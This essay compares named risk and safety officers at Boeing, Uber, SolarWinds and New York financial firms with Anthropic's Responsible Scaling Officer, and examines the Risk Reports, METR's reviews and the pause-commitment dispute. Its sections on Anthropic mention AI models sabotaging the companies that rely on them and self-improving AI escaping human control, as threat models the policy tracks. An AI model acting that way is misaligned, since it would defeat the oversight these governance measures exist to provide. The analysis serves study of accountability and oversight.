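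Boeing had begun a formal risk assessment of part removals in June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, but had not finished it when the accident happened. Its usual responses to the hazard were to revise the instructions, send out alerts and hold training sessions, and the NTSB concluded that these had not worked.

A second warning was the loss of experienced workers. Boeing lost many during the MAX grounding and the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25% and 30% in a decade. By early 2023, experienced workers were reporting that new colleagues needed more training. Boeing did not assess the overall risks of this change, though a central officer would have been well placed to do so because the change affected many teams at once.

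However, the officer's system barely reached the factory. The FAA had accepted Boeing's voluntary safety management system in December 2020, but Boeing did not expect to integrate it fully into production until 2025. Investigators interviewed 15 people connected with the 737 line, including managers, and none could explain what a safety management system was. A separate quality organisation at Boeing checked whether aircraft matched their approved designs. A missing bolt is a quality failure that becomes a safety failure when the aircraft flies, so a safety officer who leaves quality to others will miss such hazards.

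FAA inspectors did no better, recording 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023 but none involving the removal instructions. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also faulted Boeing's voluntary system for failing to identify and reduce risks in advance, and noted that the system had lacked formal FAA oversight.

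Some of Boeing's later changes rely less on anyone's vigilance. A 737 now cannot move to the next position in the factory until workers finish certain tasks, unless managers assess the risk and have a plan to reduce it. This puts some stop authority in a rule, so nobody has to volunteer to cause a delay. An AI company could similarly require certain safety tests to be completed before it releases a model. Boeing has also helped design a new plug with devices that prevent workers from fitting the wall panel over it until it is secured. Like the bridge lights that the Herald's captains had requested, these devices would make a dangerous mistake obvious.

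### Reporting since the accident

Use of Speak Up has risen sharply. Submissions had already doubled in a year before the door plug failure, according to Boeing's *2023 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023). In the first quarter of 2024, use was 500% higher than a year earlier, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Number of Boeing Workers Reporting Safety Concerns Skyrockets in 2024* (2024). Over the whole of 2024, reports rose by 220%, more than tripling. Boeing says that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Together, these figures imply that reports grew by no more than about 25% in 2025, so most of the increase came in 2024, the year of the accident.

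The increase is probably good news, because many workers had previously avoided the system. But Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* points out that Boeing did not disclose the number of reports behind the 220% rise, and its author suspects that the accident itself was partly responsible. Boeing also made the system more anonymous and more independent of line managers, held meetings about quality with more than 70,000 employees, and trained about 160,000 people to recognise and report hazards. The safety officer helped to lead this work, but the post had existed for three years before the surge. The number of reports also doesn't show how many led Boeing to change a part, a procedure or a delivery date.

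Several other things changed at about the same time. Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in the summer of 2024. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, credited him with many safety improvements but said more remained to be done, according to OPB (2025). The FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and stopped the company from expanding MAX production. A new person also took over as safety officer, reporting directly to the chief executive.

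No comparable manufacturer went through the same crashes and regulatory pressure without appointing a safety officer, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the post from the effects of new leadership, closer regulation and the shock of the accident. The door plug failure shows that creating the post was not enough to fix a known problem within three years, but it does not show whether Boeing would have been safer or more dangerous without it.

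## Security chiefs at Uber and SolarWinds

Two American security chiefs have had to defend themselves in court. A jury convicted Uber's Joe Sullivan in 2022 of covering up a data theft. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued Tim Brown of the software company SolarWinds, but it dropped the case two years later. The authorities accused both men of hiding or misdescribing problems, which is different from failing to stop hackers. Many other security chiefs still took the cases as a sign that the next breach could ruin them.

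A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting a company's computers and data. The CISO's staff look for weaknesses, set rules about passwords and access, and respond to break-ins. Like shipping's designated person ashore, a CISO often cannot fix a problem alone, because other executives usually decide how much to spend on security, when to release a product and whether to replace an old system. Attackers need only one way in, so even a careful company can suffer a breach, and outsiders struggle to tell whether a breach resulted from bad luck or negligence.

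### The second breach at Uber

In 2014 a hacker found a digital key to Uber's data in publicly visible code and downloaded information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, began investigating the company's security. Uber hired Sullivan, who had once prosecuted computer crime, as chief security officer in April 2015. He helped present Uber's security programme to the FTC and testified about it under oath on 4 November 2016.

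Ten days later, he learned that hackers had broken in again in much the same way. They had copied records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Judge McKeown (2025) recounts in the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, that Sullivan and his colleagues did not report the breach. They paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewarded researchers for reporting security flaws, normally with no more than $10,000. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data.

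Sullivan also approved statements assuring the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some was not. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017 and asked about the incident, Sullivan told him that the hackers had not downloaded anything. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

The agreement gave users less protection than it seemed to. One of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, testified that he had lied about deleting the data and that nobody at Uber asked for proof, according to Courthouse News' *Former Uber general counsel testifies ex-security chief downplayed 2016 data breach*. He later deleted it because it took up too much space on his hard drive.

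### Who else knew

In the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asking the Supreme Court to hear his case, Sullivan's lawyers count 31 other employees who knew about the incident as it unfolded, none of whom told the FTC (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026). The 31 include the chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, and two in-house lawyers.

One of them was Craig Clark, a lawyer who worked for Sullivan. He realised that the theft of licence numbers would normally oblige Uber to report the breach, but then developed a legal theory for treating the hackers as Uber's agents. Sullivan had told the team he was dealing directly with Uber's senior executives. Clark testified that he thought "we were covered" because those executives were making the decisions, according to *Fired Uber attorney testifies against ex-security chief in trial* (Courthouse News).

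This closely resembles crowding out. Clark had the legal training to see the problem but relied on people above him to deal with it. He believed that Uber's general counsel, Salle Yoo, was one of the executives involved, but she testified that she did not hear about the breach until September 2017, months after she had approved a settlement with the FTC. Sullivan had wrongly told other employees that she had been informed.

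Clark is an imperfect witness. Prosecutors had given him immunity, and he admitted lying to investigators Uber hired in 2017. He also testified that Sullivan had made a crucial change to the hackers' agreement, then conceded the next day that he had made it himself. Sullivan had also stressed secrecy to the team, so some employees may have kept quiet because they were told to, regardless of who they thought was handling the problem.

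| Person or company | Part in the events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Sullivan, chief security officer | Led the response and withheld the breach from the FTC | Lost his job; convicted of two felonies |
| Travis Kalanick, chief executive until 2017 | Knew of the breach and discussed treating it as a bug bounty | No charges |
| Craig Clark, lawyer on Sullivan's team | Developed the legal theory and drafted the agreement | Lost his job; received immunity for testifying |
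| Salle Yoo, general counsel | Did not know until September 2017 | No charges |
| Uber | Admitted responsibility for its staff's concealment | No prosecution; paid $148 million to settle with the states |

### What the jury punished

The jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime, in this case the hackers' break-in, and concealing it. Neither charge depended on whether Uber's security had been good enough. If he had reported the breach to the FTC that November, Uber would probably have faced a harsher settlement, but prosecutors would have had no cover-up to charge him with.

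Sullivan's lawyers argue that the jury convicted him for doing his job. They point out that he was not in charge of Uber's response to the FTC, that other lawyers decided whether to disclose incidents, and that his team documented its work carefully. The *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) replies that he authorised a false statement to the FTC and tried to bribe the hackers into silence. His lies to Khosrowshahi are especially hard to explain as part of an ordinary breach response.

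Sullivan also argued on appeal that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. This matters to any risk owner because reporting duties usually fall on companies. The appeal court upheld the obstruction conviction because Uber had a duty to disclose, and the jury must have found that Sullivan deliberately caused Uber to breach it. An executive can therefore be guilty of obstruction by making the company hide something, even if the executive has no legal duty to report it. The court did not decide whether someone without such a duty can commit obstruction merely by staying silent. It upheld both of Sullivan's convictions in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June.

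Prosecutors sought 15 months in prison for Sullivan, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Orrick called the case an unusual one-off and said he would send the next such defendant to prison even if they had "the character of Pope Francis" (Axios, *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach*, 2023).

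### Whether Sullivan was a scapegoat

Orrick asked at the sentencing why Kalanick had not faced charges, and called him "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan". The prosecutor declined to answer, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. An FBI agent testified that emails from soon after the breach showed Kalanick asking Sullivan to make sure Uber could treat it as a bug bounty, according to Daily Journal's *FBI agent details communication between Uber executives over breach* (2022). Kalanick later wrote to the judge in support of Sullivan but did not appear at the trial.

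Prosecutors may have had a good reason to charge only Sullivan. To convict Kalanick of obstruction, they would have had to prove that he meant to mislead the FTC, and approving an unusual payment does not prove that. Sullivan had testified to the FTC ten days before he learned of the breach, and he wrote that the news could "play very badly" given what Uber had already told the agency. The person who deals with a regulator leaves more evidence of what they knew, as Mark Forkner did at Boeing, so a risk owner is easier to prosecute than a chief executive who gives brief approvals.

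Uber also benefited from helping the prosecution. Prosecutors cited its cooperation, including in the case against Sullivan, when explaining why they would not charge the company, according to *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). They also credited its new managers with disclosing the breach and improving security. Rewarding cooperation helps prosecutors uncover wrongdoing, but it gives a company in trouble a reason to focus attention on someone who has already left.

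Khosrowshahi denied using Sullivan to move past Uber's scandals. He testified that he fired Sullivan because he "couldn't trust him anymore" (Daily Journal, *Uber CEO denies he fired cyber chief as a scapegoat*, 2022). His explanation is believable, since Sullivan had just misled him. Sullivan told the court that he should have fought for transparency. He was at fault, but he took nearly all the personal punishment for a decision that his chief executive at the time had supported.

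### The case against Tim Brown

SolarWinds makes software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 Russian state hackers hid malicious code in updates to one of its products, Orion. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers used the code to break into a smaller number of targets, including several US government agencies. Brown was the company's head of security at the time and later became its CISO.

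In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud and for weak internal controls. It was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The SEC did not sue the chief executive or chief financial officer, who had signed the company's reports to investors, but it criticised Brown for signing internal certifications that those executives relied on.

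The SEC accused the defendants of telling investors that SolarWinds' security was better than they knew it to be. It also argued that the weak security itself broke a law on accounting controls, which requires companies to restrict access to their assets. The second argument would have let the SEC treat almost any serious security weakness at a listed company as a breach of securities law.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He held that the law on accounting controls covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity in general. He also rejected the claims about SolarWinds' warnings to investors before the attack and its announcements afterwards, partly because the SEC relied on hindsight. He considered the company's blog posts and podcasts too vague to support a fraud claim.

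The surviving claim concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described strong passwords and tight limits on who could use its systems. The SEC alleged that Brown helped to publish the statement while internal documents, including his own presentations, described serious weaknesses. Under this theory, a security chief may be personally liable for fraud over a specific public claim if they know it is false or recklessly ignore whether it is true. Engelmayer had to assume at that stage that the SEC's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Brown had deceived anyone.

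The two sides announced a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025, but on 20 November they agreed to dismiss the whole case permanently. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that their filing does not explain what had changed. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Brown was still the company's CISO. No court decided whether he had done anything wrong, and a future SEC could try the same theory against somebody else.

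Under the theory, a security chief can reduce their legal risk by correcting a misleading public statement, which helps customers and investors, or by no longer writing candid internal reports, which hurts everyone. Industry leaders feared the second response, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. AI companies' safety frameworks are a lot like the Security Statement because they publicly describe what a company does internally. An AI risk owner who signs off on a framework should probably worry more about whether it is accurate than about being blamed for an accident.

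### How other security chiefs reacted

Orrick received 186 letters about Sullivan's sentence, at least one of them signed by more than 50 CISOs. Some CISOs wrote that they feared going to prison for doing their jobs. Orrick doubted that they understood the facts. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had also pushed companies towards disclosing breaches when the law was unclear. The letters came from people who wanted to help Sullivan, so they are a poor guide to the whole profession's views.

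Surveys reach more people, but most of their sponsors sell security products and benefit from alarming results. Proofpoint, a security company, surveyed 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries at the start of 2023 and again a year later. The share concerned about personal liability rose from 62% to 66%, and the share who said they would not join a company without directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives' legal costs, rose from 61% to 72%. The SEC sued Brown between the two surveys, so his case may have contributed to the increases. But most respondents worked outside the United States, and people who say they would refuse a job may still take it.

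BlackFog, another security company, commissioned a survey of about 400 security decision-makers in the United States and Britain. In it, 70% said that stories of CISOs being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the role. The wording makes that answer more likely, because it mentions the stories before asking about their effect. About four in ten thought the threat of prosecution had made boards take security more seriously, but only about one in ten said it had led to more funding. If these answers are typical, personal liability has frightened CISOs more than it has helped them.

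The evidence on disclosure covers pressure on staff to stay quiet more than what companies actually disclose. The security company Bitdefender found in 2023 that 42% of the IT and security professionals it surveyed had been told to keep quiet about a breach they believed they should report. Its 2025 survey put the figure at 58%, though with a larger and somewhat different sample. In a survey of 500 security chiefs that Splunk published in 2025, 21% said they had been pressed not to report a compliance problem, and 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their company ignored the rules, though almost certainly fewer would do it. None of these surveys shows that the Sullivan or Brown case changed how often companies disclose breaches, and there seems to be no good survey of whether CISOs now put less in writing.

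### Breach rates and lost jobs

It is hard to tell whether having a CISO prevents breaches. Companies often appoint one after an attack, or because they hold data that attackers want. A good security team also discovers breaches that a weak one would miss, so a company can appear less secure just after hiring a capable CISO.

The closest academic studies cover related roles rather than CISOs. Juhee Kwon, Jackie Rees Ulmer and Tawei Wang found in 2013 that American companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to report a breach. In 2016 Julia Higgs and three colleagues found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report one, although the difference shrank as committees aged. New committees may uncover old problems, or troubled companies may be more likely to create committees. These results fit the evidence from banks, where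 a risk officer's standing seemed to matter more than the title, but they do not show that having a CISO reduces successful attacks.

There is better evidence that technology executives lose their jobs over breaches. In 2019 Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng compared breaches at American companies by cause. When the cause was a flaw in the company's systems, the chief information officer was 72% more likely to leave. They found no such link when the cause was crime or human error. Companies therefore seem to distinguish failures that a technology executive could have prevented from those they could not, which is some reassurance against scapegoating. The study covered chief information officers, who usually control larger budgets than CISOs.

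A company can still blame the wrong person, as Equifax did. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau through a software flaw for which a fix had been available for two months. More than 400 people at Equifax had received an alert about the flaw. The company fired one of them, senior vice president Graeme Payne, for not forwarding it. The next day, its former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress that an individual had failed to pass on the instruction to install the fix. Smith had already left, as had the chief information officer and the chief security officer, so Payne did not take all the blame. But sending an alert to 400 people without checking the result is a failure of the system, and forwarding it once more might not have helped.

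### New York's two signatures

Since 2017, New York's cybersecurity rules have required most state-licensed banks, insurers and other financial companies to appoint a chief information security officer (CISO), who must report to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year. Amendments in 2023 made the board responsible for confirming that management has devoted enough resources to security. This addresses a common weakness of the post, because directors who refuse a CISO's request for money are now accountable for that decision.

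By 15 April each year, a company must either certify to the regulator that it materially complied with the rules during the previous year or file an acknowledgment that it did not, identifying the shortcomings and giving a timetable for fixing them. Since 2024, both the CISO and the highest-ranking executive have had to sign whichever document the company files.

The second signature makes it harder for a chief executive to claim not to have known. It also gives the CISO some bargaining power, because the company cannot file a certification without the CISO's signature. The option of filing an acknowledgment instead may matter even more. A CISO who thinks the company falls short can propose this lawful alternative, which takes less courage than accusing the chief executive of fraud.

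But the chief executive may sign only because the CISO has. Suppose a CISO would catch 80% of false certifications before signing, and a chief executive who checks independently would catch half of the rest. Only 10% would get through. That doubles to 20% if the chief executive trusts the CISO instead of checking, or if the chief executive checks but the CISO relaxes and catches only 60%. A second signature therefore adds safety only if both people check before signing.

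New York's rule allows signers to rely on reports and certifications from employees and suppliers. A chief executive could hardly check every system personally, but the same kind of reliance failed at the British bank TSB, where the board relied on a technology executive who had relied on a supplier's letter. After a failure, the chief executive can still say that the CISO was the expert. At SolarWinds, the internal certifications that Brown signed for his superiors became part of the case against him.

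This rule did not cover Uber, but a double signature might have changed the outcome there. If Kalanick had signed a false certification while knowing about the breach, prosecutors would have had much stronger evidence against him. But Khosrowshahi might have signed one in good faith because Sullivan had misled him, and it would have been unfair to punish the two chief executives equally. New York also requires companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours and extortion payments within 24 hours. Those deadlines would have done more than an annual certificate to expose Uber's secret $100,000 payment.

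The regulator has punished companies for false certifications. In 2022 it fined the cruise company Carnival, which held insurance licences in the state, $5 million for violations that included improperly certifying its compliance for three years. That was before the CISO and the chief executive both had to sign, and the penalty fell on the company. New York does not yet seem to have publicly penalised a CISO and a chief executive over a certificate they both signed. Until it does, CISOs have good reason to keep their own record of what they told the chief executive before signing.

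## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve its reports on how much catastrophic risk its models pose. New York similarly requires two executives to sign each financial company's cybersecurity certificate. The officer is the clearest example of an AI company executive with ongoing responsibility for risk. Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post since 2023, both while also helping to lead the company's technical work.

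### What the policy covers

The officer's job is to carry out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a framework, in September 2023, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website. The policy now covers four dangers: AI might help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, sabotage the work of companies that rely on it heavily, or speed up research so much that the other dangers arrive very quickly. For each danger, the policy sets a threshold, describes what Anthropic plans to do and recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes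 a Risk Report, which assesses these dangers and explains whether the benefits of its models justify them.

### What the officer decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists six duties for the officer. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The officer also handles reports of breaches, decides how to interpret unclear passages, and oversees the policy's implementation, including whether it gets enough resources.

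The board shares some of these decisions with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who approves it | Role of the board and the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | Chief executive and officer | Both receive it after approval, with the internal feedback |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing | Internal experts | Board and Trust | Both must approve it explicitly |
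| Change to the policy | Chief executive and officer | Board | The board consults the Trust |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic | Trust | Anthropic consults the board |

The policy seems to let the officer block a release, because the officer and the chief executive jointly control the deployment plans that follow from a Risk Report. That is much more power than shipping's designated person ashore has. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer, or who can remove them. MF Global's chief risk officer could object to the firm's bond trades, but the firm replaced him, and Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly rule out a similar outcome. An officer who refused to approve a release would probably need the board's support to keep the job.

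### How the post has changed since 2023

The officer has gained duties over time but no longer has a firm rule to enforce. Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.0, in October 2024, expanded the officer's duties and added internal criticism and outside expert advice to the process.

Both versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they were not ready. An escape clause originally applied only in an extreme emergency. Version 2.0 widened it to cover cases where a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

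Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. In April the company clarified that it can also pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

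This change makes the officer's job harder. Under the old policy, an officer who wanted a delay could point out that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Now the officer usually has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits. Boeing did the opposite after its door plug failure, relying more on fixed rules in its factory.

But the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications for rewriting the policy. Under the new policy, an officer has less reason to fear the consequences of reporting a danger honestly, but also less power to make the company act on it.

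The Trust has since gained some power. In April 2026, Version 3.2 let it request an outside review of any Risk Report and required Anthropic to have the Trust approve the reviewers.

### Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan

Sam McCandlish was the Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over. McCandlish remained chief technology officer. The company does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan.

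Kaplan therefore helps lead the research he is supposed to restrain. Under the three lines model, different people would do those two jobs. If Kaplan concludes that an AI model is too dangerous to release, he delays his colleagues' work and admits that their safeguards are inadequate. As a co-founder, he presumably also has a large financial stake in the company. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having any financial interest in it or close personal relationships with its staff, but sets no such condition for the officer.

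The arrangement also has advantages. A chief science officer can understand the test results without relying on a summary, hears about new models early, and has the standing to argue with the chief executive. The studies of banks suggest that a risk officer's standing matters more than the title, and an independent officer whom researchers ignored could easily be worse. Anthropic could get some of the benefits of both expertise and independence by keeping a senior scientist as the officer and giving someone outside research the power to appeal to the board.

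The post's combination of duties is probably a bigger problem than Kaplan's other job. The officer helps write the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and receives complaints that the company has broken them. Even an honest person doing all four will tend to judge a borderline decision the same way when someone complains about it as when they first approved it.

### How an employee reports a breach

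Anthropic's noncompliance policy gives staff a way to challenge the company's decisions. According to AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while separate policies cover other misconduct. Outside research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models can apparently use the noncompliance policy too.

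An employee who is unsure whether something is a breach can start with an informal inquiry, an option Anthropic added in February 2026. The next step is a formal report, which the employee can sign or send anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The employee can choose who receives it from options that must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

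The company must then investigate promptly, record what it finds and correct any breach. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't name an investigator, but handling these reports is one of the officer's duties. The board receives a quarterly update on the reports, including those the company could not substantiate. This makes it harder for the officer to dismiss a complaint quietly. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

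Anthropic requires at least one recipient of a report about the officer's own conduct to be a board member. On El Faro, by contrast, the captain controlled the only phone the crew could have used to complain about him. But Anthropic's rule does not explicitly exclude the officer from handling such a report. There is also a gap for complaints about decisions the officer and the chief executive made together, since an executive who doesn't report to the officer probably reports to the chief executive. Automatically sending any complaint about a joint decision to the board would be a sensible fix.

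The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require managers to pass on concerns they hear in conversation, so any such duty has to come from the separate noncompliance policy. Many people will mention a worry to their manager before they consider a formal report, and at Boeing, managers did not always enter such concerns into the safety system. Anthropic's staff may find it easier to post in Slack. In an online discussion of the reporting line, one person wrote that they would just post a concern in the most suitable channel, and that this happens occasionally. Many colleagues would then see the problem at once, though it takes some confidence to post about a senior executive.

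### Whether the design keeps other people watching

Anthropic has tried to keep its other employees involved. It must share each complete Risk Report with at least 200 of them and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. It collects internal criticism of each report and shares it with the board and the Trust along with the report. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

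The number of readers may matter less than how easily they can object. In the volunteer's dilemma, if the personal downside of objecting is a fifth of what each person gains when someone objects, 200 people who all notice the same error would all stay quiet about 20% of the time, slightly more often than ten people would. Reducing the downside to a twentieth of the gain lowers the failure rate for 200 people to about 5%. Real groups seem to do better than this, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who can spot the error. Still, anonymity and protection from retaliation probably help more than adding another hundred readers.

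Until July 2026, the policy entitled all regular-clearance staff to the unredacted report. Anthropic narrowed access because some information was both important to the risk assessment and very sensitive, and because the company was growing. Those are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but the change leaves fewer people able to compare what the company knows with what it publishes.

The design spreads the work of noticing problems widely and concentrates decisions in two people. It could crowd out staff diligence if employees assume that Kaplan has already considered their concerns. Nobody has published the number of noncompliance reports, or how many led to a delay or a change, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens.

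### Lapses and precautions

Anthropic disclosed its first lapses in October 2024, after reviewing a year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they might have underestimated what the model could do. The company had also replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy. In another area, its tests were not designed to show whether a model was a safe distance below the danger threshold. Anthropic (2026) judged that all of this posed minimal risk. The company responded both by improving how it tracked compliance and by loosening the rules, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

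Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), there was an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. Classifiers are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material, and they are central to Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

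That gap lasted almost a year at a company with a named owner, a reporting channel and many employees who care about safety. Perhaps each person assumed someone else was checking the classifiers, or perhaps the checks everyone relied on could not detect the gap. If the checks were at fault, extra vigilance would have achieved little without a new source of information.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the report, but would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His praise assumes the company has not left out the worst mistakes.

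Anthropic also activated its strict ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold for helping to make biological weapons. These safeguards include classifiers and stronger security against theft. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A named officer is useful in this situation because somebody has to decide before the evidence is complete.

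The company handled a second ambiguous case less cautiously. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, it removed the threshold and the commitment to make an affirmative case that a model beyond it was safe enough. The sabotage report shows some care, but the rule was not much of a constraint if the company could remove it just as it became hard to satisfy.

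### METR and the August 2026 report

The replacement threshold concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The company revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the current version, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

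Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, through more computing and better algorithms. A year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

The public version of the August report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective computing power by about 76 in a year, compared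 with 81 at the threshold of two.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own later estimate of the speed-up ranged from about 1.3 to 3. The threshold's definition also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, so a finding that the models have not yet crossed it is even less reassuring.

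The policy required both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the August report. If Kaplan still held the latter post, he approved a public statement about the speed of research that he helps to lead. The policy also required Anthropic to give the full report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could have compared it with the public version. Some may have objected privately, but the public learned of the discrepancy from METR, about 12 weeks after the report came out.

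Anthropic may have unintentionally overstated the evidence in the public version when it removed details to avoid helping competitors. The private version was candid, which suggests the officer was not ignoring the problem. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

Review by METR adds independence that a second signature from inside Anthropic cannot, because METR does not have to defend the original decision or meet the company's release schedule. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them.

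An earlier review of the report's section on misaligned AI had tighter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A company with such a veto will probably allow most criticism, but readers might not find out about a review it had blocked.

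Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) went further than her METR colleagues' review of the August report. Cotra had not worked on METR's investigation, but she concluded from its published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

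### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Eight days after that filing, critics published a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the attempt "reckless". The statement's organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. On this view, the officer's independence hardly matters, because the policy no longer requires anyone to stop when the danger becomes too great.

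Anthropic had explained the change in February by saying that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not settle whether a model was dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

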